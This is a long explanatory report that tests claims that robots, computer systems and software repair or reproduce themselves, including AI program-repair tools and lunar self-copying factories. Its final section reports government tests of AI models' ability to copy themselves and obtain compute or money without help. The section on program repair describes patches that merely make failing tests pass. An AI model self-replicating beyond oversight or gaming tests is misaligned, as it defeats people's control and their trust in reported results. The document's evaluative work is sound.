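Swapping an empty battery isn't a repair, because batteries normally run down with use. It would count as one if the robot detected a faulty battery, replaced it with a working one and confirmed that its normal running time had returned. UBTECH claims only that the robot can do the routine swap, and MixNews adds that the robot still needs maintenance and repair.

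The swap is still valuable. Suppose a robot works for two hours on a charge. If it then stops for 90 minutes to recharge, it works 57% of the time. If it stops for three minutes to change the battery, it works 98% of the time. The factory has to buy extra batteries and a charging station, but nobody has to walk over to the robot every two hours.

When a humanoid robot breaks down, people come to repair it. In September 2026 the Japanese company GMO presented a "humanoid ambulance" for on-site repairs. According to James (2026), in *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs*, the vehicle carries engineers, spare parts and a spare robot. The spare robot keeps the work going while the engineers repair the broken one.

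Robots that service other robots are most advanced in space, where sending an engineer is rarely possible. In 2020 a Northrop Grumman spacecraft docked with a communications satellite that was running out of fuel and took over steering it. People on the ground planned and supervised the mission. The spacecraft extended the satellite's life but didn't repair anything, and a servicing robot can also break down.

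### What partial self-repair is worth

A machine can gain a great deal from repairing only some of its faults. The usual measure is availability, or uptime, the share of time in which the machine works:

uptime = average working time between faults / (average working time between faults + average repair time)

Suppose a robot has a fault after every 200 hours of work and a person takes 10 hours to repair it. Its uptime is 200 / 210, or 95.2%. Now suppose the robot can fix 80% of its faults in half an hour. The average repair time falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 hours, and uptime rises to 200 / 202.4, or 98.8%. The robot still needs a person for one fault in five, or once every 1,000 working hours.

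The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Average repair time | Uptime | Working hours between human repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fix every fault | 10 hours | 95.2% | 200 |
| Robot fixes 80% in half an hour | 2.4 hours | 98.8% | 1,000 |
| Robot fixes 80% instantly | 2 hours | 99.0% | 1,000 |
| Robot fixes 95% in half an hour | 0.98 hours | 99.5% | 4,000 |
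| Robot fixes the easiest 80% in half an hour | 6.4 hours | 96.9% | 1,000 |

As Amdahl's law would suggest, making the automatic repairs instant hardly helps, while covering more kinds of fault helps much more.

The last row is probably the most realistic, because engineers will normally automate the easy repairs first. The other rows assume that the faults left for people take as long to repair as the average fault did before. If people used to fix the easy 80% in 5 hours each and the rest in 30, the average was still 10 hours. Automating the easy repairs leaves people with the 30-hour ones, so uptime rises only to 96.9%.

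If people fixed every fault, about 48 robots in a fleet of 1,000 such robots would be waiting for or undergoing human repair at any moment. If the robots fixed the easy faults themselves, the number would fall only to about 29, even though each robot would need a person a fifth as often. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its robots fix 80% of their own faults and still need well over half of its repair staff.

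Mistakes in the fifth step can also make the figures look better than they are. If a robot wrongly reports that a repair worked, the broken machine appears in the log as working. Completed work, such as the number of boxes moved per week, is a safer measure.

Uptime also doesn't measure the work that piles up during a repair. Turyshev gives the example of a water-treatment plant in a space settlement that stops for ten days in every 35. It has only 25 days to process 35 days' waste, so its capacity has to be at least 1.4 times the normal flow.

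Uptime is the wrong measure for a machine that people can't reach. In a factory, the robot in the second row would be working 98.8% of the time. On Mars, it would stop for good at the first fault it couldn't fix itself, after an average of about 1,000 working hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

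## Testing claims that computer systems and software repair themselves

Damaged information is much easier to repair than a physical part, such as a worn gear in a robot, because a computer can replace a damaged file with a copy that costs almost nothing and is as good as the original. The computer can check the copy in seconds and go back to the previous version if a repair makes things worse.

However, copying can only restore an earlier state. It helps when a correct program stops because the machine running it failed. If the program itself is wrong, every copy contains the same mistake, and a person or a computer has to write new code. Computers now routinely use copies to recover from machine failures. They have also become much better at correcting code, but it is harder to tell when those repairs have succeeded.

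### Keeping a training run going

The thousands of GPUs that train a large language model depend on each other so closely that one failure can stop them all. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. During 54 days of training, the job stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Operators or scheduled maintenance caused 47 of the stops. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The GPUs weren't unusually unreliable, since 419 stops among 16,384 GPUs in 54 days is one per GPU about every 5.8 years.

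Later papers have quoted the 2.8 hours loosely. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 2.7 hours as the average time to failure, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 2.78 hours as the interval between hardware failures. The interval is 3.1 hours without the planned stops and about 4 hours for hardware faults alone.

Recovery has four parts:

- **Health checks** look for signs of trouble, such as an overheating GPU or a dead network link.
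- **Checkpoints** are saved copies of the half-trained model, from which the job can resume.
- **Isolation** removes the suspect machine from the job.
- **Restarting** puts a spare machine in its place and loads the latest checkpoint.

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 servers with a total of 480 GPUs, with four more servers kept in reserve. The team had hardware problems almost every week. Each time, they replaced the failed server with a spare and relaunched the job from the last checkpoint.

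*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand because the software for training models had no automatic recovery. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a smaller project where someone had to submit a new job after every error. At Meta, by contrast, only three interruptions in 54 days needed "significant manual intervention", and automation handled the rest. Some of those may still have needed minor intervention, but the difference is large.

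Fast recovery matters because thousands of GPUs sit idle until it finishes. Suppose a job stops every 2.8 hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. Each stop loses an average of 15 minutes of work. If restarting takes 10 minutes, the job loses 25 of every 168 minutes, or 15% of its time. Saving after every step and restarting in two minutes would cut the loss to little more than 1%. Meta kept its GPUs doing useful training more than 90% of the time.

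### ByteDance's faster version

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has since automated more of the diagnosis. Its system, ByteRobust, checks GPUs every 10 seconds and network parts every 30. Without these checks, a job can hang for about ten minutes before the training software times out. ByteRobust also saves a checkpoint after every training step, which slows training by less than 1%.

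When a check points clearly to one machine, the system removes it. Otherwise it runs tests and, if they find nothing, retries the job. If the job still fails, the system undoes recent changes to the training code. Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine that the health checks had flagged fixed 33% of failures, retrying the job fixed 23%, and undoing code changes fixed 9%.

A GPU that gives wrong answers without reporting an error is harder to find. ByteRobust looks for the faulty machine by running a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines. In an example with 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the first run groups consecutive machines in fours, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second run groups every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method assumes that a single machine is at fault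 and that the error shows up in both runs. Only about 1% of failures needed this method.

ByteRobust often doesn't find the exact fault. If a job hangs without an error message, the system compares what the machines were doing and removes the whole group containing the ones that differed from the rest. On a 9,600-GPU job, it typically removes six or seven healthy machines along with one or two faulty ones. In one case the system removed six machines and resumed training. Engineers learned that two of the six had defective GPUs only after several days of background testing.

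This approach kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time. Each percentage point of productive time on such a job equals about 207,000 GPU-hours, or more than $400,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The figure comes from ByteDance's own engineers, who also report the system's weak points. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detects only 70% of the faults that silently corrupt results. When the model's calculations produced invalid numbers, resolving the problem took 71 minutes on average, compared with a minute and a half for the most common type of GPU error. In one incident, the diagnostic tool slowed the GPUs by removing a setting that engineers had applied earlier.

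The training job repairs itself by the five-step test used for robots, because the system detects the trouble, responds and confirms that training has resumed. However, the faulty GPU remains broken. When new code is faulty, the system goes back to an older version, and the job runs without the new feature until the team that wrote the code corrects it.

### Who replaces the broken parts

A cluster that removed faulty machines without repairing or replacing them would slowly run out. If each of the 148 stops that Meta blamed on faulty GPUs had permanently disabled an eight-GPU server, the job would have lost 7% of its servers in under eight weeks.

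Replacement is mostly manual work. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe the process in large data centres. Software detects the fault and issues a ticket with the part and its location, and a technician goes to fix it, usually within days and sometimes within hours. For a bad network link, the technician first unplugs the transceiver, a small device that converts electrical signals into light, and plugs it back in. This works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the optical fibre. After that, the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable and finally the network switch.

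Hong and colleagues at Microsoft built prototype robots for the first two of these repairs. One finds a transceiver among the cables, grips it and reseats it. Another separates the transceiver from the fibre, then cleans and inspects them. It can inspect eight fibres in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, but it calls for human help if it can't confirm that they are clean. The researchers were not trying to lay new cables. They placed their robots between partial automation, in which people supervise specialised tasks, and high automation, in which people supervise only lightly. They thought a fully self-maintaining data centre was many years away.

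In a separate experiment at Microsoft, one robot arm moved cables aside while a second inserted a transceiver into the cleared port.

Trials have since moved into working data centres. Meta has tested two-armed robots on cabling in Iowa since June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), summarising WIRED's reporting. In August 2026 the robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. In Ohio, Meta is testing other robots that reseat components. One worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs. But Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems, which are among the most powerful it could install. The head of a robotics company told WIRED that the field had produced many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

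Redesigning the equipment may be easier than building a better robot hand. SoftBank (2025) has developed a server rack that makes the electrical and network connections without cables, so a robot can install or replace a server by pushing it in. The server is then more like the detachable modules that some experimental robots swap. Somebody still has to make the replacement server and bring it to the robot.

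### How software repairs software

Faulty code needs something new instead of a copy. Automated program repair, as researchers call it, usually follows a cycle:

1. **Find the fault.** The tool runs the program's tests and looks for code that runs when a test fails but seldom when one passes.
2. **Generate a patch.** Older tools deleted lines, copied them from elsewhere or altered them at random. Newer ones ask a language model to write the change.
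3. **Run the tests.** If any test fails, the tool tries another patch.
4. **Review.** A person reads the patch and decides whether to accept it.

A computer can repeat the first three steps thousands of times in the hours a mechanic might need for one engine. But the tool checks its work against the tests, which cover only a few of the program's possible inputs.

For example, a calendar program might treat every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. If it is tested on 2023, 2024 and 1900, it fails only the last test, because 1900 was not a leap year. The table compares the real rule with two patches that pass all three tests. Under the real rule, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The repair tool is not given the results for 2000 and 2100.

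| Version | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2000 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | no | yes | **yes (wrong)** | yes | **yes (wrong)** |
| Patch A: exclude years divisible by 100 | no | yes | no | **no (wrong)** | no |
| Patch B: exclude 1900 | no | yes | no | yes | **yes (wrong)** |
| Real rule | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Researchers call patches like these plausible but incorrect. Patch A is an honest mistake that many people would make. Patch B only makes the failing test pass, and one more test for the year 2000 would not have exposed it.

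The error has badly distorted published results. The repair tool GenProg became famous in 2012 for reportedly fixing 55 of 105 bugs at $8 each. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined the patches and found only two of them correct. Most failed the original tests, but mistakes in how the GenProg experiments ran those tests had hidden the failures. Many others only deleted part of the program. The MIT team then built a tool that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

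Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two members of that team, later showed why more searching doesn't solve this. Among the patches a tool could try, wrong patches that passed the tests were typically at least hundreds of times as common as correct ones. If a search contains one correct patch and 200 wrong ones that pass, a tool that picks a passing patch at random will be right about 0.5% of the time.

Language models do much better because they have learned what sensible code looks like and don't choose at random, but they still make the same kind of error. In 2025 You Wang and colleagues studied AI patches for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real bugs from open-source software, which anyone can read and modify. They found that 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed other tests that the projects' own developers had written. In 2026 METR asked maintainers, the people who look after such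 projects, to review AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half. Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written, so a rejection doesn't always mean a failed repair. The models also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of repair without human help was the AI Cyber Challenge, held in August 2025 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch security flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes the systems as fully autonomous. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second and won $3 million, says the rules prohibited human interaction.

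The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, so they knew what the systems ought to find. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them. All 11 patches were for Java programs, although six of the 18 flaws were in C.

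The success rate depends on which total the 43 patched flaws are divided by. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which makes the rate 61%. On its results page, DARPA states that the teams patched 68% of the flaws "identified", but they found 54, which would make the rate 80%. The 68% figure fits only a total of 63, the number of challenges that ARPA-H gives. All these rates count a flaw as patched if any of the seven teams' systems patched it, so a buyer can infer little from them about how a single system would perform.

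Progress was fast by any of these counts. By DARPA's percentages, 25% of the flaws had been patched at the semifinal a year earlier. Patching took 45 minutes on average.

DARPA reports a cost of about $152 per successful task, but a task could be proving that a flaw exists, patching it, assessing a bug report or a combination of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates the cost of a patch, since the money also paid for searching for flaws and for several teams to work on the same flaw. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes two years of salaries for the engineers who built the systems.

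DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million more to use their systems on important open-source software. They had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this effort ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This stage involved people again, because the teams had to deal with each project's maintainers, and DARPA tracked how they did so. The 83 figure counts flaws found, so it can't be compared with the 43 patches in the final.

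### CodeMender and its reviewers

Google DeepMind has taken automated repair further into everyday use. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in October that, in its first six months, its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. CodeMender tests its own patches before passing them to people for review, a step that Google emphasized, according to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*.

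In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016 by running programs on many automatically generated inputs. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz supplies an input that makes a program crash, and CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on that input and still passes its other tests. For now, the system covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs.

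A reproducible crash is a great help to a repair tool because it is a clear sign of failure, with very few false alarms. But stopping the crash doesn't prove that a patch is right. A patch could stop it by making the program ignore part of its input, and the program would then pass the tests unless another one used that part.

CodeMender automates most of the diagnosis and patch writing, but people can still reject a patch. In addition to the automatic checks, Google's engineers review the proposed patches, which Google describes as a temporary measure during the trial phase. The project's maintainers then decide whether to use them.

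Kilian and Ingram also acknowledge that many maintainers have received large numbers of AI-written patches that cost more to sort and review than they were worth. A little arithmetic shows how this happens. If writing a fix takes a maintainer *w* hours, reviewing one takes *r* hours, and a share *q* of the patches is good enough to use, then the average time saved per patch is

*qw* − *r*

Suppose a programmer needs two hours to write a fix and half an hour to review one generated by a repair tool. If half the tool's patches are good, each review saves 30 minutes on average. If only one in ten is good, each review wastes 18 minutes on average.

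### Judging a repair rate

The most useful check is a set of tests that the repair tool can't access while it works. They should cover what the program did correctly before as well as the reported fault, since deleting a feature is an easy way to stop it from failing. The bugs should also be newer than the model's training data. Otherwise that data may include the real fix, which is often public.

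Another good measure is the share of patches that maintainers accept unchanged. If a person had to rewrite half of a patch, the tool helped with the repair but didn't complete it. The denominator should be every fault the tool attempted, because a company can raise its acceptance rate by submitting only the easiest patches. The 72 accepted fixes from Google's CodeMender show that it can do useful work, but its success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

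Some failures appear only after a patch has been in use for a while. The old fault may return in a slightly different form, or the patch may break something that no test covered. Suppose a tool tries to repair 100 faults. Seventy patches pass the visible tests, 55 also pass the hidden ones, and maintainers accept 40 unchanged. If four of those 40 faults return within six months and three other patches cause new ones, the tool has made 33 lasting repairs. An advertiser could truthfully report that 70 patches passed the visible tests. Nobody can know about the seven later failures when the tool goes on sale.

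## Testing claims that machines reproduce themselves

Self-repair keeps a machine working but doesn't add new ones. If machines could copy themselves without help, their numbers would grow exponentially, from one to two to four to eight, for as long as materials and energy lasted. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes a 1979 NASA working group that considered sending 100 tons of machinery to the Moon to make a million tons of solar cells. The group estimated that the work would take 6,000 years with ordinary machinery and less than 20 with machinery that could copy itself.

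Testing a claim that a machine has reproduced itself requires checking whether the copy can make another copy and what the parent machine received. The second check matters because a machine that receives almost finished copies does little of the building itself.

### How a machine can contain its own description

Some people have argued that self-reproduction is impossible in principle. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) sets out the best-known objection. To build a copy, a machine needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

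John von Neumann found a way around this in the late 1940s. His design has four parts:

- The **constructor** reads a description and builds the machine it describes out of loose parts.
- The **copier** duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The **controller** runs the constructor and the copier in the right order.
- The **description** covers the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

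*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how von Neumann's machine reproduces itself. The controller first has the copier make two copies of the machine's description. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. Because the machine uses the description both as instructions and as something to copy, the description doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, though von Neumann worked out his design before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

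The copier, which duplicates a machine's description, is easy to overlook. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out that a constructor given its own description can build another constructor. But the new one has no description, so it can't reproduce unless somebody supplies one.

Von Neumann first imagined a machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions on a tape, and either joins it to the others or throws it back. He wanted a version he could analyse mathematically, so he moved the design to an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He could prove that a pattern of squares on this grid can build a copy of itself. The first complete computer simulation, which used slightly different rules, came only in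 1995. The machine took up 6,329 squares and its description 145,315, and making one copy took 63 billion steps.

The proof settles the logical question but leaves out most of the engineering. The squares of a grid use no energy, never wear out and are always available. Even the floating machine has a supply of ready-made parts of exactly the right kinds.

Errors are another omission. Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimated that a self-copying lunar factory would need about 272 billion bits to describe it. If a copier got one bit in a trillion wrong, about 76% of the copies would be perfect. At one in ten billion, the average copy would contain about 27 mistakes. Check bits like those in computer memory can correct copying errors, but they can't repair worn gears. If a robot had to work alone for a year to build a copy, and ran for an average of 1,000 hours before a fault it couldn't fix, it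 would finish about once in 6,400 attempts, assuming the same risk in every hour. A factory would do better because its machines could repair each other, but the number of machines would still grow only if each one made more than one working copy, on average, before it broke down for good.

### Measuring closure

Freitas and Merkle divide closure, the share of what a copy needs that the system supplies itself, into matter, energy and information. They call a system self-replicating if it produces all of its own structure, even if people control it remotely. A test of such claims therefore needs to count human labour separately, because a system can make every part of itself and still depend on people for every decision.

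A system can fail to supply its parts in several ways. A factory that contains 500 bearings may be unable to make bearings, may make only 400 for each copy, or may make all 500 so slowly that the old ones wear out first. NASA's study called the corresponding requirements qualitative, quantitative and throughput closure.

Filling one gap can open others, because a machine that makes bearings has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary give a condition for when this process ends. Let a machine have *N* kinds of part, and suppose that making each kind requires, on average, λ new kinds of part in the extra equipment. That equipment needs equipment too, so the total number of kinds is

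*N*(1 + λ + λ² + …) = *N* / (1 − λ), if λ is less than 1

Starting from a machine with 1,000 kinds of part, the collection grows to 2,000 kinds if λ is 0.5 and to 10,000 if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1 or more, the number of kinds grows without limit. In practice λ should fall as the collection grows, because a lathe already in it can make parts for many other machines.

The list must end, because the world's factories together make all their own equipment. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who made this argument about American factories. But those factories also contain millions of people. Freitas and Zachary acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient collection of machines could be. Freitas and Merkle's other example is Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars. It shows how much one site can make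 from raw materials, but it did not build other car plants.

The choice of starting materials can make reproduction trivial or extremely hard. NASA's study describes a hypothetical robot that "reproduces" just by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. The table ranges from trivial cases like this one to extremely hard ones.

| What the machine receives | What it has to do | How far anyone has got |
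|---|---|---|
| A complete copy without its fuse | Insert the fuse | Trivial |
| Modules with motors and computers inside | Collect and join them | Laboratory robots |
| Separate motors, chips, bearings and gears | Build the modules as well | Proposed as a later stage |
| Plastic and metal stock | Make the parts as well | 3D printers, for some of their parts |
| Ore and sunlight | Mine and refine the materials as well | Designs for lunar factories |

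### What robots, printers and frog cells have copied

Most demonstrations start with ready-made modules. In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University described robots made of ten-centimetre cubes, each split diagonally so that one half could swivel against the other. Electromagnets held the cubes together. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes one at a time and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The researchers placed the new cubes at fixed feeding points, and the table supplied the electricity. Each cube already contained its motor and the complete program, so the first tower didn't have to copy a description of itself.

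Other early robots also worked in prepared settings. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes autonomous replicators made from Lego. One such robot, at Johns Hopkins University, followed lines on the floor to collect ready-made sub-assemblies and join them into a copy of itself. In 2022, researchers at MIT presented robots designed to assemble structures and other robots from small lattice blocks. The blocks carry power and data, so the robots don't have to connect wires, but people make the blocks. The researchers thought a fully autonomous version was still years away.

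The newest robots need less preparation of their surroundings but more human help. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues at Columbia University reported a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal", both built from the same kind of module. Each module has a battery, a microcontroller, two motors and magnets. An operator watched the parent seal and steered it to five scattered modules with commands to step forward, turn left or turn right. The new modules then folded into a second seal, and a programmed movement pulled the two robots apart. The parent kept all its original modules, as in budding.

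Each design succeeded once, and the operator judged by eye whether the magnets had connected. The offspring could move, but the team hadn't tested whether it could make another copy. Since it has the same hardware as its parent, it probably could if someone steered it and gave it five more modules. That would pass the second-generation check, though with little closure, because people supplied the modules and made the decisions.

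3D printers make some of their own parts from simpler material. The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, designed a printer that could print parts for another printer. The project usually said that early models could print about half their parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but these were the easier parts to make. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery, 2016) states that RepRap can copy only its plastic pieces. Its metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors have to come from elsewhere, and a person has to assemble the printer. Counting parts also treats a plastic bracket as equal to the computer that controls the machine.

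Living material has gone through more generations because its modules can do far more. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues placed clusters of frog embryo cells in a dish with tens of thousands of loose ones. As the clusters swam, they pushed loose cells into piles, and large enough piles developed into new swimming clusters within about five days. Round clusters reproduced for two generations at most. A computer search suggested a C-shape, which raised the maximum to four.

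The swimming clusters did gather their own offspring without being steered. But the researchers supplied fresh cells for each generation, and each cell already contained its own energy store, its DNA and the machinery to read it. The offspring didn't inherit the C-shape either, since the piles grew into round clusters. The experiment shows that simple movement can produce copies when the parts organise themselves, which motors and microchips don't do.

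### A factory on the Moon

NASA's summer 1980 study remains the best-known attempt to design a machine that can copy itself starting from ore. It proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Five robots would melt the lunar soil into paving slabs, and others would dig up soil for the factory to separate into useful elements. The factory would make and assemble parts under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary, who described the design, allowed a year to set up the factory, which would then make 100 tons of its own components each year, enough for one copy.

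These figures were assumptions rather than results. Freitas and Zachary chose 100 tons partly because it was about four times the lunar payload of an Apollo mission, and they called the one-year copying time a trial value. They called the numbers for the separate systems crude estimates.

The growth they calculated depends on how the factories divide the work. If each builds its own copy, the number doubles every year after the setup year, which gives 512 factories after ten years. If they all work together on one copy at a time, two factories finish the next one in half a year, three in a third of a year, and so on. The time to reach *N* factories is then

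1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* ≈ ln *N* + 0.58 years

This is exponential growth at a continuous rate of 1 a year, so the doubling time is ln 2, or about 0.69 years. After ten years there would be about 12,000 factories, which could make more than a million tons a year. But the calculation assumes that a thousand factories can build a copy a thousand times as fast as one. A casting takes the same time to cool however many machines there are, and steps like that would soon limit the growth rate, by Amdahl's law.

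Freitas and Zachary also calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to get its chemical elements. Their lunar design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. In either case, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would supply more than 90% of the material by weight. The last few percent require much more soil because they include the rarest elements. The calculation doesn't cover whether the factory could turn these elements into working parts, such as silicon into chips.

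They also cite estimates of 90% to 96% closure, but these come from studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that a self-copying factory could supply that much of its own needs.

The study laid out a development plan in stages, each starting from simpler parts than the last. In the first stage, a computer with robot arms would assemble another computer and another set of arms from ready-made sections. Later the arms would build those sections from chips, motors and gears, and eventually they would build the machines that make the parts. NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the plan. The modular robots built since then are all still at the first stage.

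### Why a few percent of imports matters

Suppose a machine weighs 1,000 kilograms and has 96% closure by weight. Each copy needs 40 kilograms of imports, which engineers call "vitamin parts" because the human body also needs small amounts of things it can't make. If *m* is the machine's mass and *c* its closure, the imports needed for *n* doublings are

(1 − *c*) × *m* × (2ⁿ − 1)

Ten doublings turn one machine into 1,024. At 40 kilograms of imports each, the 1,023 copies need about 41 tonnes. The eleventh doubling alone needs about another 41 tonnes.

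| Closure by weight | Imports per copy | Total for 10 doublings | Total for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 kg | 1,023 tonnes | 1.05 million tonnes |
| 96% | 40 kg | 41 tonnes | 42,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1 kg | 1 tonne | 1,050 tonnes |

Going from no closure to 96% cuts the imports needed to a twenty-fifth, which could decide whether a project is affordable. But the imports needed still grow as fast as the population. If rockets can deliver only 4 tonnes a year, the machines can make only 100 copies a year, however many machines there are. Growth then stops being exponential, even though 96% of every machine comes from local material.

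A weight percentage also doesn't show which parts are missing. Friedman put microchips at the top of the list of vitamin parts because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a machine 35,000 times as heavy as the chips inside it, making one chip a minute, would produce its own weight in chips in 24 days. The equipment would therefore make chips fast enough, but it is hard to build. Ball bearings and precision instruments raise similar difficulties.

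Freitas and Merkle think much smaller machines could escape this problem. They describe a design for a molecular arm, which nobody has built. It would have only about 50 parts and would place a million atoms a second, enough to match its own weight in about four seconds.

### The case for starting with partial closure

The most detailed answer to the problem of making chips is to import them at first and make them later. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that develops over six generations of equipment. The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes. Its electronics weigh only about 390 kilograms, or 5%, so importing them is cheap while the industry is small.

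People on Earth would operate the robots remotely at first. The second generation would be cruder than the first and 2.5 times as heavy, because it would consist of poor alloys made from lunar soil. Later generations would improve, and the share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90% in the third generation to 100% in the sixth. In the slower version of the model, 12 tonnes of launches over about 20 years produce 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, 41 tonnes of launches produce as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. (It is a coincidence that 41 tonnes also appears in the worked example.)

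Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" for this industry. They argue that businesses on Earth don't copy themselves whole and that one laboratory on the Moon could make chips for every other site. Sharing a chip plant is the best answer to Friedman's objection. A 10,000-tonne plant would be impractical for a single one-tonne robot, but it would add only 1% to the weight of a million of them. However, the system has to become very large before it can do without imports.

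In the model by Metzger and colleagues, the mass of imports grows exponentially if the machines never become able to make chips. The results also depend heavily on other assumptions. If the machines have solar power 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth falls by more than a factor of ten. The main cases assume that 3D printers make 0.5 kg of parts an hour, but commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the commercial speed, each generation of machines might have to work for ten years to make the next. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting parts in moulds to speed this up.

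The paper's weakest assumption is that, after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as easily as people do on Earth. A spreadsheet can be used to calculate how much such robots would be worth, but not to predict whether they will exist. The model also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators.

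Ellery's design uses vacuum tubes instead of chips. He estimates that a modern chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 complex processes, which rules it out as part of a self-copying machine. Vacuum tubes need simpler materials and can last for decades; one in a BBC transmitter ran for more than 232,000 hours. Printed motors would drive the printers, lathes, drills and rovers. From this he concludes that physical self-replicating machines are "within reach".

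His experiments support only parts of that conclusion. His group had printed steel layers for a motor's core, but had not printed a complete working motor or the electronic circuits. A circuit with two artificial neurons steered a small robot around obstacles, but prospecting for ore and assembling motors would take far more computing. The early computer Colossus, Ellery's example, had 2,400 tubes, while the H100 has 80 billion transistors. Tubes would be easier to supply than chips, but the machines would find it harder to make decisions with them, so more of the control might have to come from Earth.

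Ellery also sees an advantage in making the machines depend on one imported material. Making silicone plastic for insulation requires chlorine, which is scarce on the Moon, so he would import it as salt. The process recycles the chlorine, but a growing population of machines would need more of it. People could therefore stop the machines from multiplying by withholding the salt.

More recent proposals also try to reduce what has to come from Earth. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, suggests landing a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it copies itself. *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing*, from Space Settlement Progress, describes a design by Yordanov and Sotirov that keeps the imported processors in a central hub. This should reduce the imports per machine if one hub can direct many simpler machines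 that have no processors of their own. Neither design tests whether robots can do the work.

### Copying software

A computer program can copy itself perfectly in seconds, and self-copying programs have existed since the 1960s. Freitas and Merkle treat computer viruses as proof that complete information closure is possible. But a virus runs on machines that people built, bought and plugged in. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* notes that even copying a file depends on an operating system that can carry out the command.

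The expensive part of copying a large AI model is obtaining the computer to run it. Suppose a model needs eight H100s, at about $3 an hour each. A thousand copies would cost $24,000 an hour, and the number could keep doubling only if somebody paid the rent or the copies obtained the money or machines on their own.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured some of the skills a model would need to reproduce itself. In December 2025 it reported that the best models' success rate on tests of these skills had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These controlled tests covered each step separately, but in practice a model would have to complete the steps in sequence while people tried to stop it. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions at that time. That judgement applies to the models of 2025, and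 newer ones would need fresh tests.

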